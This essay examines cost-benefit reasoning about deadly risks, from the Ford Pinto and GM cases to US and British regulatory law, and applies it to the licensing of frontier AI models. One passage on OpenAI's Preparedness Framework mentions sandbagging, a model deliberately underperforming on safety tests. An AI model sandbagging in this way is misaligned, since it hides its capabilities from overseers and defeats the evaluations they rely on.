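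Ford used the regulator's own value in a memo written for the regulator. That doesn't clear the company of the original charge, which concerned how it designed the Pinto and how long it took to fix the car. The memo is poor evidence about those decisions.

The calculation was flawed because NHTSA's figure for the cost of a death mainly measured what the person would have produced, which is very different from what people would pay to be safer. *What's Your Life Worth?*, in Mother Jones, printed NHTSA's breakdown, which included about $173,000 for lost production, and reported that nobody in the government or at Ford could explain the $10,000 for pain and suffering. If the other figures stayed the same, the changes would have been worth making at any value above about $690,000 per death prevented. EPA's current value of a statistical life is roughly $1.6 million in 1973 prices, and using it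 would have raised the benefits to about $305 million, more than twice the costs.

A disinterested official using NHTSA's value of life would have reached the same bad conclusion as Ford, so greed isn't needed to explain it. Ford's interest still mattered, because Ford supplied the estimate of $11 per vehicle and had little reason to look for a better value of life when the official one suited it. Ford may also have influenced the official value, since Mother Jones reported that NHTSA had produced it under pressure from the car industry.

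### Why companies may prefer not to calculate

The economist W. Kip Viscusi has tested how jurors react when a company does a cost-benefit analysis like Ford's. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had decided against a safety improvement and whose customers had then died. In some versions the company had done a cost-benefit analysis, and the value it placed on a life varied. The mock jurors tended to set higher punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than compensate its victims, when it had done the analysis. The awards tended to be larger still when the company had used a higher value of life. Perhaps the higher value gave jurors a bigger number to start from when deciding how much it would take to hurt the company.

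These were hypothetical cases, but Viscusi thinks carmakers have learned the same lesson from real verdicts. General Motors had a list of words its staff were not to write, including "defect", "dangerous" and "safety". In 2014 the company paid a $35 million fine for failing to report a faulty ignition switch, which it eventually linked to 124 deaths. In 2007 it had put the cost of a recall at about $100 million, and there is no sign that anyone there estimated the benefit. At the $9.2 million per life that the US Department of Transportation was using by 2014, preventing 124 deaths would have been worth $1.14 billion. Nobody could have known the full death toll in 2007, but preventing even 11 deaths would have justified the recall.

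The jurors' reaction is understandable, since there is something chilling about a company that calculates how many customers will burn and decides to let them. But people also died because General Motors never did the calculation. A company's financial interest is a good reason for outsiders to check its calculations and make the final decision, but it doesn't justify the company in not calculating at all.

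It is also unclear how far money explains the behaviour of AI developers. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian politicians that people in the industry want to make "tons of money", but also that some of them want AI to replace humanity. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, suspects that glory and ambition drive Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, more than commercial incentives do. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the theory that developers warn of extinction to raise their share prices, because their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. That is a fair defence of their sincerity, but it also means that they are imposing a risk they believe in. Developers who want to go down in history for creating a new kind of mind are hardly more impartial about that risk than those who want to be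 rich.

### Whether the people at risk have to agree

Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with their two closest relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger would of course refuse. AI developers, unlike the driver, have not asked the people they are putting at risk.

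Requiring each person's consent would give each of 8 billion people a veto, and nobody could build anything that affected many others. Sven Ove Hansson thinks that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because people couldn't opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't suit large engineering projects, and asks for collective consent instead. That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in 2025 he thought neither condition was met. In his later essay, he wants a solid majority of the world's population to approve before anyone builds an AI far more capable than people. He criticizes Nick Bostrom for never mentioning consent when Bostrom has calculated that people alive today could gain from taking even a large risk of extinction.

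If 51% of people vote to take a risk, the other 49% bear it without having accepted it. Nagel would presumably say that the vote gives the decision authority without making it everyone's choice. That authority matters even if the decision is a good one. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, observe that the people who decide about an AI system, benefit from it and bear its risks may be different people. Those who have no say depend on those who decide, and are in danger of being dominated by them. A developer with an excellent estimate and good intentions would still be deciding, without a vote, whether billions of other people live.

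Other companies also endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Airlines do this when they fly over people, but they operate under rules that public authorities made and enforce. If a legislature set similar rules for frontier AI, a developer that followed them could claim a similar mandate. The lack of a mandate is therefore a strong objection to a company that decides alone, but acting under a licence would make it much weaker.

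*Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) starts from the fact that some people are more cautious than others, so some could reasonably reject a limit on risk that others would accept. As a substitute for asking permission, it proposes calculating the population's average risk preference and permitting only risks below it. A business could then respect the public's attitude to risk instead of its own.

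An average can be a poor guide to what most people want, though. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and, as Häggström reports, puts his own at 2%. Suppose one person in a hundred agrees with Aaronson and everyone else would accept at most one in a million. The average of those limits would be about 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times what 99% of people would accept. Using the median would avoid this, but it would still expose up to half the population to more risk than they wanted.

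### The reply that everyone imposes risks

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks these objections would condemn everyday activities. We risk running somebody over when we drive to work and giving someone the flu when we talk to them. Decker concludes that putting other people at risk of death can't be wrong in itself, and adds that critics who say the risk from AI is too large are arguing about numbers and have accepted that consequences decide the matter.

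The first part of this is right, and hardly any contractualist would deny it. The second part doesn't follow, because a person can think that size matters without thinking that the total decides. There may be a limit to what any individual should have to bear for others. Driving also differs from releasing a frontier model in more than size. Most drivers impose roughly the same risk on one another in return for the same freedom, and they need a licence, must obey speed limits and usually must carry insurance. A developer shares the danger of extinction with everybody else, which makes its position easier to defend than that of a factory that poisons a distant river, but its owners stand to gain far more than most of the people they endanger.

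Decker also believes that if you offered everyone alive immortality in exchange for some risk of death, they would take it. Häggström expects that most people would react with disbelief. Neither gives survey evidence. If Decker is right, though, democratic approval should be easy to get, and developers have less excuse for going ahead without it.

### Who can remove the decision-maker

A regulator answers indirectly to voters, because they elect the politicians who appoint its leaders and write its laws. A developer answers to its shareholders, its customers and to some extent its employees, and most of the people its models might kill belong to none of these groups.

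In *Principles for the AGI Race* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can), William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, describes how little prevented the company's chief executive from releasing a dangerous model. He recalls the drafting of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the policy it adopted in 2023 for testing dangerous models. In biology, the framework's highest risk level, "Critical", meant a model that could help create a new threat which "could cause millions of deaths and significantly disrupt public life". The first draft did not commit OpenAI to withholding such a model. During the discussion, a senior executive asked whether one might want to release it in some situations.

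Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release models at the "High" or "Critical" level unless it could reduce the risk. As written, the commitment ruled out the kind of calculation the executive had in mind, because no benefit could make up for a Critical risk. But the chief executive decided whether a model had become safe enough, and he could overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It was unclear whether anyone outside the company would be involved.

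A limit's reliability depends on correctly judging whether a model falls below it. Häggström notes that tests can't cover every situation a model will meet, and that a capable model might deliberately do badly on them. In a 2025 update to the framework, OpenAI listed this behaviour, known as sandbagging, among the abilities it was studying but did not yet test for.

Saunders would let companies keep weighing benefits against risks, since he doubts that anyone will understand these systems well enough to prove them safe. He wants developers to seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and at least to involve people who have no great wealth or power at stake. He also wants to keep out the bias of people who have spent years building a system and making it safe, because they find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong. He wants developers to examine harms and benefits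 with equal rigour when they make the case for release, and independent reviewers to check it. He suggests that benefits ten times the harms might be enough, if the developer is confident that it hasn't made a tenfold error. The model that prevents 20,000 deaths and causes 8,000 would fail that test because its ratio is only 2.5 to 1, although an official who simply compared totals would approve it.

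Employees can sometimes hold a company to account when outsiders can't. But Saunders reports that OpenAI gave departing staff agreements that threatened them with the loss of millions of dollars in vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI took steps to undo the agreements only after they became public. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon said both companies were "gambling with our lives". The accusation may have alerted the public, but the people Coxon accused kept their jobs.

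The ability to vote officials out protects people less against extinction than against other disasters, because it works partly by punishing mistakes afterwards and extinction would leave no voters. Elections could still help beforehand if candidates had to say what risks they would allow.

### Taxes and compensation

A government can tax people who gain and compensate people who lose. At the EPA's figure, the risk from Häggström's one-in-a-million model costs the world $85.6 billion. If the model also raised the world's income by $90 billion, a world government could tax the people who gained, pay everyone $10.70 for the risk, and have $4.4 billion left. The developer could do this only if it received nearly all of the $90 billion. Usually much of the gain from a new product goes to its users. If the developer received a tenth, it could pay each person about $1.10.

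Companies can also compensate people by paying damages or buying insurance, and a law that made them liable would give them a reason to take care. The airlines in Endörfer's example are private companies, and they can pay the people their aircraft injure. Governments often approve a policy because the winners could compensate the losers, but then never arrange the compensation. An official who has the power to tax but leaves the losers with nothing has done no more for them than the company has.

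Neither a developer nor a state can compensate anyone after an extinction, and neither could afford to pay everyone in advance for bearing a 1% risk of one. The difference in their ability to compensate victims therefore matters most for moderate dangers whose victims survive or leave families behind. A state can also direct the benefits to people who would otherwise miss them, for example by paying for medicines that an AI model helped discover.

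### Whose interests go into the sum

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Goodin's case for utilitarianism gives little support to their position, because it is about public servants who have a duty to the public. A researcher at a private company who applies the same theory has no such duty and may have a very different idea of whose welfare counts.

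The result depends heavily on whose lives are counted. If creating a happy AI is worth as much as creating a happy person, a one-in-a-million chance of creating 10 million billion happy AIs adds 10 billion expected lives to the benefits. That is more than the number of people alive, so the expected benefits could outweigh the deaths even if the project were certain to kill everyone. A regulator who included those lives in a published analysis would have to defend the choice to courts, legislators and the press, whereas a company could include them without telling anybody.

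*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion among effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can), contains several replies to Hendrycks. One participant says the movement worries about human extinction almost obsessively. Utilitarians can favour human survival because they doubt that AIs will have good lives, or any feelings at all. Another points out that an AI with the wrong goals wouldn't produce a universe full of happiness, so anyone who wanted one would first have to make AI safe. A participant also complains that Hendrycks treats impartiality as mistaken because its conclusions are unwelcome, and says slave owners could have objected to it for the same reason.

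These replies show that a utilitarian needn't want to gamble with humanity. They answer the worry about private power less well, because they depend on what each researcher happens to believe about machines' feelings. People outside the company can't check or overrule those beliefs.

### What happens if one developer stops

Developers have another defence, which Krueger summarised as "If we don't do it, somebody else will" (openparliament.ca). Suppose a careful company believes its model has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and that a careless rival would otherwise build one first with a 3% chance. If the careful company can replace its rival by taking the lead, it prevents 80 million expected deaths. On this argument, the company is like a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would probably die without it.

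Surgeons normally need the patient's permission, however, so the comparison raises the problem of consent again. The calculation also depends on the rival giving up. If the rival releases its model anyway, and the risks are independent, the combined chance of extinction is about 4.9%, and the careful company has added about 155 million expected deaths to those its rival would have caused alone. Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one, and some of them must be wrong.

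Saunders would allow racing only if developers write down when they would stop, find out how close their competitors really are, and seriously try to negotiate. At OpenAI he saw one attempt at an alternative, which made no progress. He also mentions a clause under which OpenAI might merge with or assist a competitor, though he thought it mostly unrealistic.

In September 2026 Amodei called for cooperation between developers and between countries to "pace" the frontier, as Franzen reported. This suggests at least one developer doesn't think the race has to continue as it is. If no company can safely stop alone, the natural remedy is a public authority that can make them all stop together. The race may excuse a developer for continuing in the meantime, but it is also a reason for a public authority, rather than the developer, to make the decision.

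### When officials are no better placed

Officials are not always less biased than companies, though the case for leaving the decision to them assumes they are. The car industry helped shape the value of life that Ford later used to argue against a safety rule. According to *1978: Ford Pinto Recall*, Ford's managers also met the regulator in 1966, and one result was an informal agreement that carmakers could use cost-benefit analysis in safety decisions. If developers influenced an AI regulator in the same way, it could end up giving official authority to the developers' own calculation.

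Officials can also be less cautious than the company they oversee. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts how, in February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a threat to the national security supply chain. The government was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let it use the company's models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Other developers, including OpenAI, quickly offered to take Anthropic's place.

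Governments also race. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth. Häggström recounts that the three who examined the problem found this very unlikely but ended their report by calling further work on it "highly desirable". Saunders is more reassured by their calculations and could accept the test on that evidence, though he thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high. The officials in charge had some public authority, but they had kept the project secret from most of Congress, and voters did not know there was a decision to make. Saunders would want officials to avoid a similar race with China over AI by relying on people who track what China is actually building, instead of acting on the thought that "maybe China could be scary".

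Nagel's essay opens with the remark that "the great modern crimes are public crimes", and he warns that a public role can make people feel that their actions in it aren't really their own. The greater freedom he allows officials depends on courts, elections and rights that restrain them. An official who decides in secret, or punishes a company for its scruples, has a much weaker claim to that freedom.

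Even a fair and open regulator has a mandate only from its own country. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if an American official approved a model with a 1% chance of killing everyone, more than 7.6 billion of the people at risk would be foreigners who had no vote. Nagel lets states favour their own citizens, "though not at any cost whatever to the rest of the world". A farmer in Kenya can't vote the American official out of office and won't receive any of the taxes that American developers pay. The official may be more impartial than the developer, but has no better mandate from that farmer.

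## What American and British law lets regulators weigh

American officials may weigh expected deaths against benefits only if Congress allows it, because agencies get all their powers from statutes. Some statutes forbid the comparison, some leave it to the agency and some require it. The Supreme Court has often had to decide which of these a statute does by interpreting a word or two.

### Statutes that put safety first

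Workers who breathe cotton dust can get byssinosis, or brown lung. In the 1970s more than 35,000 current and retired American cotton mill workers, about one in twelve, had its most disabling form. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards, limited workers' exposure to the dust. Textile companies sued, arguing that OSHA had not shown a reasonable relationship between the rule's costs and its benefits.

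The Court ruled for OSHA in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), usually called the Cotton Dust case. Congress had told OSHA to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible", and Justice William Brennan read "feasible" in its dictionary sense, "capable of being done". He reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and had put workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was possible. When Congress wanted agencies to do the weighing, it had said so, as in a 1936 law on flood control.

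This is much like Waisman's feasibility standard. OSHA doesn't have to decide what a healthy lung is worth, but it can't demand precautions that would ruin the whole industry.

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, also can't regulate every conceivable danger. In the Benzene case (1980), the Supreme Court struck down an OSHA rule that cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million of workplace air to one. Four of the five justices in the majority held that OSHA must first show a significant risk, because a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from cancer after a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a reasonable person might well worry about a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. OSHA could use its judgement about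 risks between these, and it could err on the side of safety if reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

Measured in powers of ten, Häggström's one-in-a-million model is exactly halfway between Stevens's examples. But Stevens was considering each person's odds, and a danger to everybody at once might be significant even if it were much less likely.

The Clean Air Act is stricter about cost. It tells EPA to set national limits for common pollutants that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), industry groups argued that EPA should have considered cost before tightening its limits on ozone and soot. They pointed out that very strict limits could damage health by closing industries and impoverishing the people who depend on them. Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that this was "unquestionably true". But he reasoned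 that Congress must have known it too, and had left cost out of this part of the Act on purpose, since it had mentioned cost explicitly in other parts.

Under the ruling, EPA could still compare one health effect with another. Earlier in the same litigation, an appeals court had told EPA to consider evidence that ground-level ozone protects people from some of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, and the Supreme Court left that part of the decision alone. Under this statute, an official may therefore weigh the deaths a pollutant causes against the deaths it prevents, but may not consider financial costs.

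A statute this strict can be hard to use. Until 1990 EPA had to regulate toxic air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety", and for many of them only a level of zero seemed to qualify. EPA had issued only eight standards by then, according to *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter. Congress responded by listing 186 pollutants and telling EPA to base its standards on the best available controls. An AI law that required a margin of safety could stall regulation in the same way, since no one can show that a frontier model carries no risk of catastrophe.

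### Statutes that allow or require weighing

Power plants that draw cooling water from rivers kill billions of fish and shellfish a year. Under the Clean Water Act, their intakes must use the "best technology available" for minimising the harm. Recirculating the water would save the most fish, but at existing plants it would have cost about $3.5 billion a year, nine times as much as the measures EPA chose. In *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), the Court let EPA consider that difference in cost. Scalia, again writing for the majority, reasoned that the "best" technology could be the most efficient one, and that minimising harm need not mean reducing it as far as possible.

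The Clean Water Act provision did not mention cost either, and in *Whitman* the same omission had barred EPA from considering cost. Scalia explained that this provision named no factors at all. If EPA could not consider cost because the provision did not mention it, EPA could not consider anything else either, and would have no basis for a decision.

The decision concerned fish, so it doesn't settle how judges would read a similar statute about human deaths. But it shows how much a monetary analysis can leave out. As Stevens objected in dissent, EPA had put a price on only the 1.8% of affected fish that people would have caught.

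In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court went further and required the agency to consider cost. Congress had told EPA to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". EPA found that it was, treating cost as irrelevant. It separately estimated that the regulation would cost nearly $10 billion a year and that reducing the toxic pollutants would bring benefits of $4–6 million a year. The same equipment would also remove soot, a benefit EPA valued at $37–90 billion a year, mostly because fewer people would die early.

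The Court ruled 5–4 against EPA. "No regulation is 'appropriate' if it does significantly more harm than good", Scalia wrote. He defined cost as any disadvantage of a rule, including damage to health. But he did not require EPA to put a money value on each advantage and disadvantage, and he left open whether the soot benefits could count. When EPA reconsidered, it counted them and again found regulation justified.

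### How the White House reviews rules

Presidents have also required a review of rules, whether or not the statute makes cost relevant. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, agencies send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. For the largest rules, agencies must also estimate costs and benefits and, as far as the statute allows, show that the benefits "justify" the costs. President Reagan's earlier order required benefits to "outweigh" costs, which left less room for benefits that can't be measured in money.

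According to OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a rule is economically significant if it will affect the economy by $100 million a year or materially harm, among other things, public health or safety. The Biden administration had raised the threshold to $200 million, but it has since returned to $100 million.

No court enforces the order. An agency that skips the analysis answers only to the president, who can let the rule through anyway. Agencies have withdrawn about 6% of rules during OIRA's review, sometimes for political reasons rather than cost. The review has led EPA to put dollar values on the lives its national air limits would save, although *Whitman* forbids it to compare those values with the cost when it sets the limits.

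The instructions for these analyses are in a guidance document called Circular A-4. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump's order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025) required the budget office to restore the 2003 version, and the office did so the next month.

The two versions differ most in their discount rates. A discount rate is the percentage by which an analyst reduces a benefit for each year people must wait for it. The 2023 version used 2%, while the 2003 version calls for results at both 3% and 7%. A benefit worth $1 million in 50 years is worth about $372,000 today at 2%, $228,000 at 3% and $34,000 at 7%. Under the older version, analysts should also focus on costs and benefits to Americans and report effects abroad separately.

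Trump's order also told agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, regardless of the benefits. In October 2025 an OIRA memo cut the time for reviewing deregulation from 90 days to 28, and to 14 for some repeals. It also said that agencies need not quantify certain benefits of deregulation, such as greater private freedom. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that earlier presidents of both parties often overruled the economists but still accepted that analysis led to better rules. He thinks a future president who favours regulation now has little reason to ask for detailed analysis either.

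### EPA stops putting a price on cleaner air

In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a money value on the lives that some of its air pollution rules save. The change accompanied *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a rule on emissions from gas turbines. EPA said its earlier analyses had given the public a "false sense of precision" about the value of reducing ozone and fine particles, or soot. It would stop pricing those benefits until it was confident enough in its methods, but would still estimate the tons of pollution.

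EPA expected the turbine rule to cut nitrogen oxides by only 15 to 296 tons in 2032. But The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that staff were told in an internal email to put the new wording into the analyses for all proposals from EPA's air office. Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told Carrier Management (2026) that the air rules account for "a dominant share" of the deaths prevented by recent EPA regulations.

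The EPA denied that it was valuing lives at nothing. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits, and a spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not putting a dollar value on a health effect "does not equal" ignoring it.

That is logically true, and opponents of pricing lives have said something similar for decades. But it is less convincing when EPA still puts a dollar figure on industry's costs. A reader who sees millions of dollars on one side and tons of nitrogen oxides on the other can't tell how many people the rule would save, let alone whether saving them is worth the money. The law professor Caroline Cecot makes a similar argument in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*. She adds that costs are uncertain too, and that EPA cited no new evidence against its old method. EPA could have dealt with a lack of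 precision by publishing a wide range.

The change doesn't let EPA ignore deaths when it sets national air limits, because *Whitman* still requires those limits to protect health regardless of cost. Arnold & Porter think a court is very unlikely to require money values for rules like the turbine standards, because Congress did not make those standards depend on a comparison of cost with health. Cecot thinks a court could still find that EPA had ignored an important part of the problem, which is a ground for overturning a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions.

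Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026) reported that environmental groups and the oil and gas industry both challenged the turbine rule in the federal appeals court in Washington in March 2026. In July, EPA (2026) corrected technical and typographical errors in the rule's text.

In a related case, EPA asked the same court to throw out a tighter soot limit from 2024, partly because the agency's previous leaders hadn't considered what the limit would cost businesses. The judges unanimously refused on 26 June (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). The Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to review the holding that EPA may not consider cost when it revises such a limit early. If the Court takes the case, it could narrow *Whitman*.

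### The British test

British safety law has required a comparison of risk and cost for much longer, but it favours the people at risk. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Board, which ran Britain's coal mines, had a duty to make the road safe so far as was reasonably practicable. It argued that propping up every road in its mines would cost too much.

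The Court of Appeal ruled against the Board. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and must do so before any accident happens. The owner may leave the risk in place only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Board had not shown this, and its estimate for every road was irrelevant because some roads were more likely to collapse than others.

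Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect employees and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer prosecuted under the Act has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

Nobody has set the ratio of costs to benefits that counts as grossly disproportionate. At the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, government inspectors suggested that costs up to three times the benefits might be reasonable for protecting workers. For the public, they suggested twice the benefits where the risk was low and ten times where it was high. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, an operator might have to spend up to £20 million to prevent one death among neighbours who face a high risk.

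This helps people in the position of Waisman's fishers. The rule that would protect them failed an ordinary cost-benefit test, but its cost was only 1.2 times its benefit. That is hardly a gross disproportion, so a British regulator would probably require the precaution.

The safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also limits how much risk any benefit can justify. It set out the main limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001):

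| Risk | Chance each year | HSE's view |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker | More than 1 in 1,000 | Intolerable |
| Death of a particular member of the public | More than 1 in 10,000 | Intolerable |
| Death of either | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |
| One accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people | More than 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable |

HSE expects an operator to reduce an intolerable risk or stop the activity, except in extraordinary circumstances. If the risk is tolerable but not yet broadly acceptable, the operator must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it was worth. Once the risk is broadly acceptable, HSE usually doesn't press for more, although the legal duty remains.

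An official using these limits is therefore not just maximising total benefit. A contractualist would welcome the limit on what each person has to bear, and a utilitarian would recognise the weighing of risks against benefits below that limit. The separate limit on large accidents is needed because a disaster can kill many people even if it is unlikely to kill any particular person.

The gamble, with its 1% chance of killing everyone, and the toll, which is certain to kill 1% of people, would both fail. If the danger falls within a year, each exposes every person to a risk of death 100 times the annual limit for the public.

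In Häggström's model, a single release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be at the edge of the broadly acceptable range for each person. It would also be well within the limit for large accidents, which is the same for 50 deaths as for 8 billion. A hundred such releases in a year would just about reach the limit for members of the public.

HSE wrote these rules for factories and railways, and reading them as permission to risk extinction would be unreasonable. If the limit for large accidents fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8 billion deaths would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. Britain's nuclear inspectors are stricter than HSE's general limit. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, their upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year and their target is 1 in 10 million. The risk from Häggström's model falls between those figures, so even under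 the nuclear standard its developer would have to show that no further precaution was reasonably practicable.

The 1974 Act might already apply to a developer working in Britain. In 1993 the Court of Appeal considered the prosecution of the Science Museum, whose cooling towers contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. It held that prosecutors needed to prove only a possibility of danger, not that anyone had breathed in the bacteria. Applying that reasoning to the release of an AI model would be new, and a court might well think the decision to do so should be left to Parliament.

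### Who could make a federal rule on frontier AI

No American agency has a general power to license frontier models. The voluntary review that President Trump set up in June 2026 doesn't give any agency that power, and a president can't create it without Congress.

Existing statutes cover parts of the problem. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, a power the government used against Anthropic's models in 2026. The export-control statute exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on judicial review, so a developer would find it hard to challenge one for costing too much. But a power over exports is an awkward basis for deciding what Americans may use at home. The Federal Trade Commission can stop unfair business practices, but Congress has defined these as practices that injure consumers more than they benefit consumers or competition.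 A ban under that power would therefore have to pass a cost-benefit test.

An agency that stretched an old statute to cover all of AI would probably lose in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, as it had done in *Entergy*.

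Congress would therefore have to pass a new law, and the wording could determine what the agency may count. Suppose the agency is considering whether to forbid Häggström's model, which would cause 8,000 deaths in expectation. As before, the model would also prevent 20,000 deaths in expectation and add $90 billion to the world's income. If Congress borrowed wording from existing statutes, the results might be as follows.

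| Wording of the AI law | Closest case | May the agency count the 20,000 lives? | May it count the $90 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the public with "an adequate margin of safety" | *Whitman* | Perhaps, as an effect on health | No |
| Reduce the risk "to the extent feasible" | Cotton Dust | Probably not | Only if the rule threatens the whole industry |
| Require the "best technology available" | *Entergy* | Probably, if it wants to | Probably, if it wants to |
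| Regulate if "appropriate and necessary" | *Michigan* | It must consider them | It must consider it |

The first row is uncertain because ozone blocks ultraviolet light directly, whereas a model would save lives only after scientists used it to find a drug and doctors prescribed that drug. A judge could decide that this benefit is too indirect, as Scalia did with the health effects of closing industries.

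### Counting lost innovation

Whatever the statute said, the agency would probably have to send OIRA an analysis that counted the lost benefits of AI as costs of the rule. At EPA's figure of $10.7 million per death, forbidding the model would prevent deaths valued at $85.6 billion. It would also forgo $90 billion in income and lives saved by the drug valued at $214 billion, so on those figures the ban's costs would exceed its benefits.

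The drug would take time, so suppose the danger comes at once and the drug saves its patients 20 years later. Leaving the income out, the lives it saves are worth about $144 billion today at a discount rate of 2% and $118 billion at 3%, so the ban still fails. At 7% they are worth $55 billion, less than the $85.6 billion on the other side, so the ban passes. An agency that followed the 2003 circular would report both results, with the ban failing at 3% and passing at 7%. People who want fast AI development often describe distant benefits, and high discount rates weaken their case as much as the case for protecting future generations.

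Counting only Americans would change the result again. Of the 8,000 expected deaths, about 340 would be American, valued at $3.6 billion. If half the patients whom the drug saved were American, their lives would be valued at $107 billion before discounting, or $28 billion even at a 7% discount rate. The ban would then fail at every discount rate, because the calculation would exclude about 96% of the expected deaths from a worldwide danger while counting American patients and profits in full.

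LawAI, a legal research institute, anticipated some of these problems in its comments on the draft of the 2023 circular. It wanted agencies to consider catastrophic and existential risks even when they were very unlikely, and to include future generations when examining who gains and who loses. It also recommended a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm. The usual reason for discounting is that people can invest a resource now and have more of it later, which doesn't apply to something permanently lost.

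The return to the 2003 circular has left these proposals with little official support. One of LawAI's arguments still applies because it rests on Executive Order 12866 itself. The order covers rules that materially harm public health or safety, so LawAI thinks OIRA should treat any rule that might raise or lower the risk of catastrophe as significant, even if it costs little. That would include a small deregulatory rule that removed a safety test.

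The 2003 circular does offer one useful method when an agency can't estimate a benefit. In a break-even analysis, the agency works out how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to pay for itself. Take a testing rule that costs $10 billion a year, including the value of delayed products. At EPA's figure, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $3.6 quadrillion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that by:

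$10 billion ÷ $3.6 quadrillion = about 1 in 360,000

If everyone in the world is counted, reducing the risk by about 1 in 8.6 million would be enough. An official could then ask whether the tests are likely to reduce it by that much, which is still a judgement but is easier than estimating the risk from scratch.

Trump's ten-for-one order could be a bigger obstacle than any of this, since it would require offsetting repeals no matter how many lives an AI rule saved. But it exempts national security rules, and an administration that wanted to control frontier AI could easily describe its rule as one.

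### Whether a court could strike the rule down

A court could strike down an AI rule because the agency ignored cost. After *Michigan*, it would almost certainly do so if Congress had told the agency to regulate only where "appropriate". The outcome would be less certain if the AI law did not mention cost. In a 2016 dissent that Arnold & Porter quote, Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge and now on the Supreme Court, argued that common sense requires agencies to consider costs and benefits unless Congress tells them not to. But in 2025 the appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to federal rules, refused to recognise a general duty to balance quantifiable costs and benefits.

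Judges have also struck down rules because the agency weighed costs and benefits poorly. In 1989 EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, under a statute that let it act against "unreasonable" risks by the least burdensome means. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). It calculated that banning three of the product types would cost $200–300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years, and remarked that more people would die from swallowing toothpicks in that time. It also faulted EPA for not properly examining the dangers of substitutes, including the risk that cars with asbestos-free brakes would crash more often.

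A developer could make the same complaint about an AI rule if the regulator had ignored the patients the rule would harm. The developer could also cite a 1992 case about fuel-economy standards. The regulator had played down evidence that the standards led to smaller cars, in which more people died. The appeals court in Washington sent the decision back because the government owed the public "reasonable candor" about that trade-off, but it did not forbid the trade-off itself.

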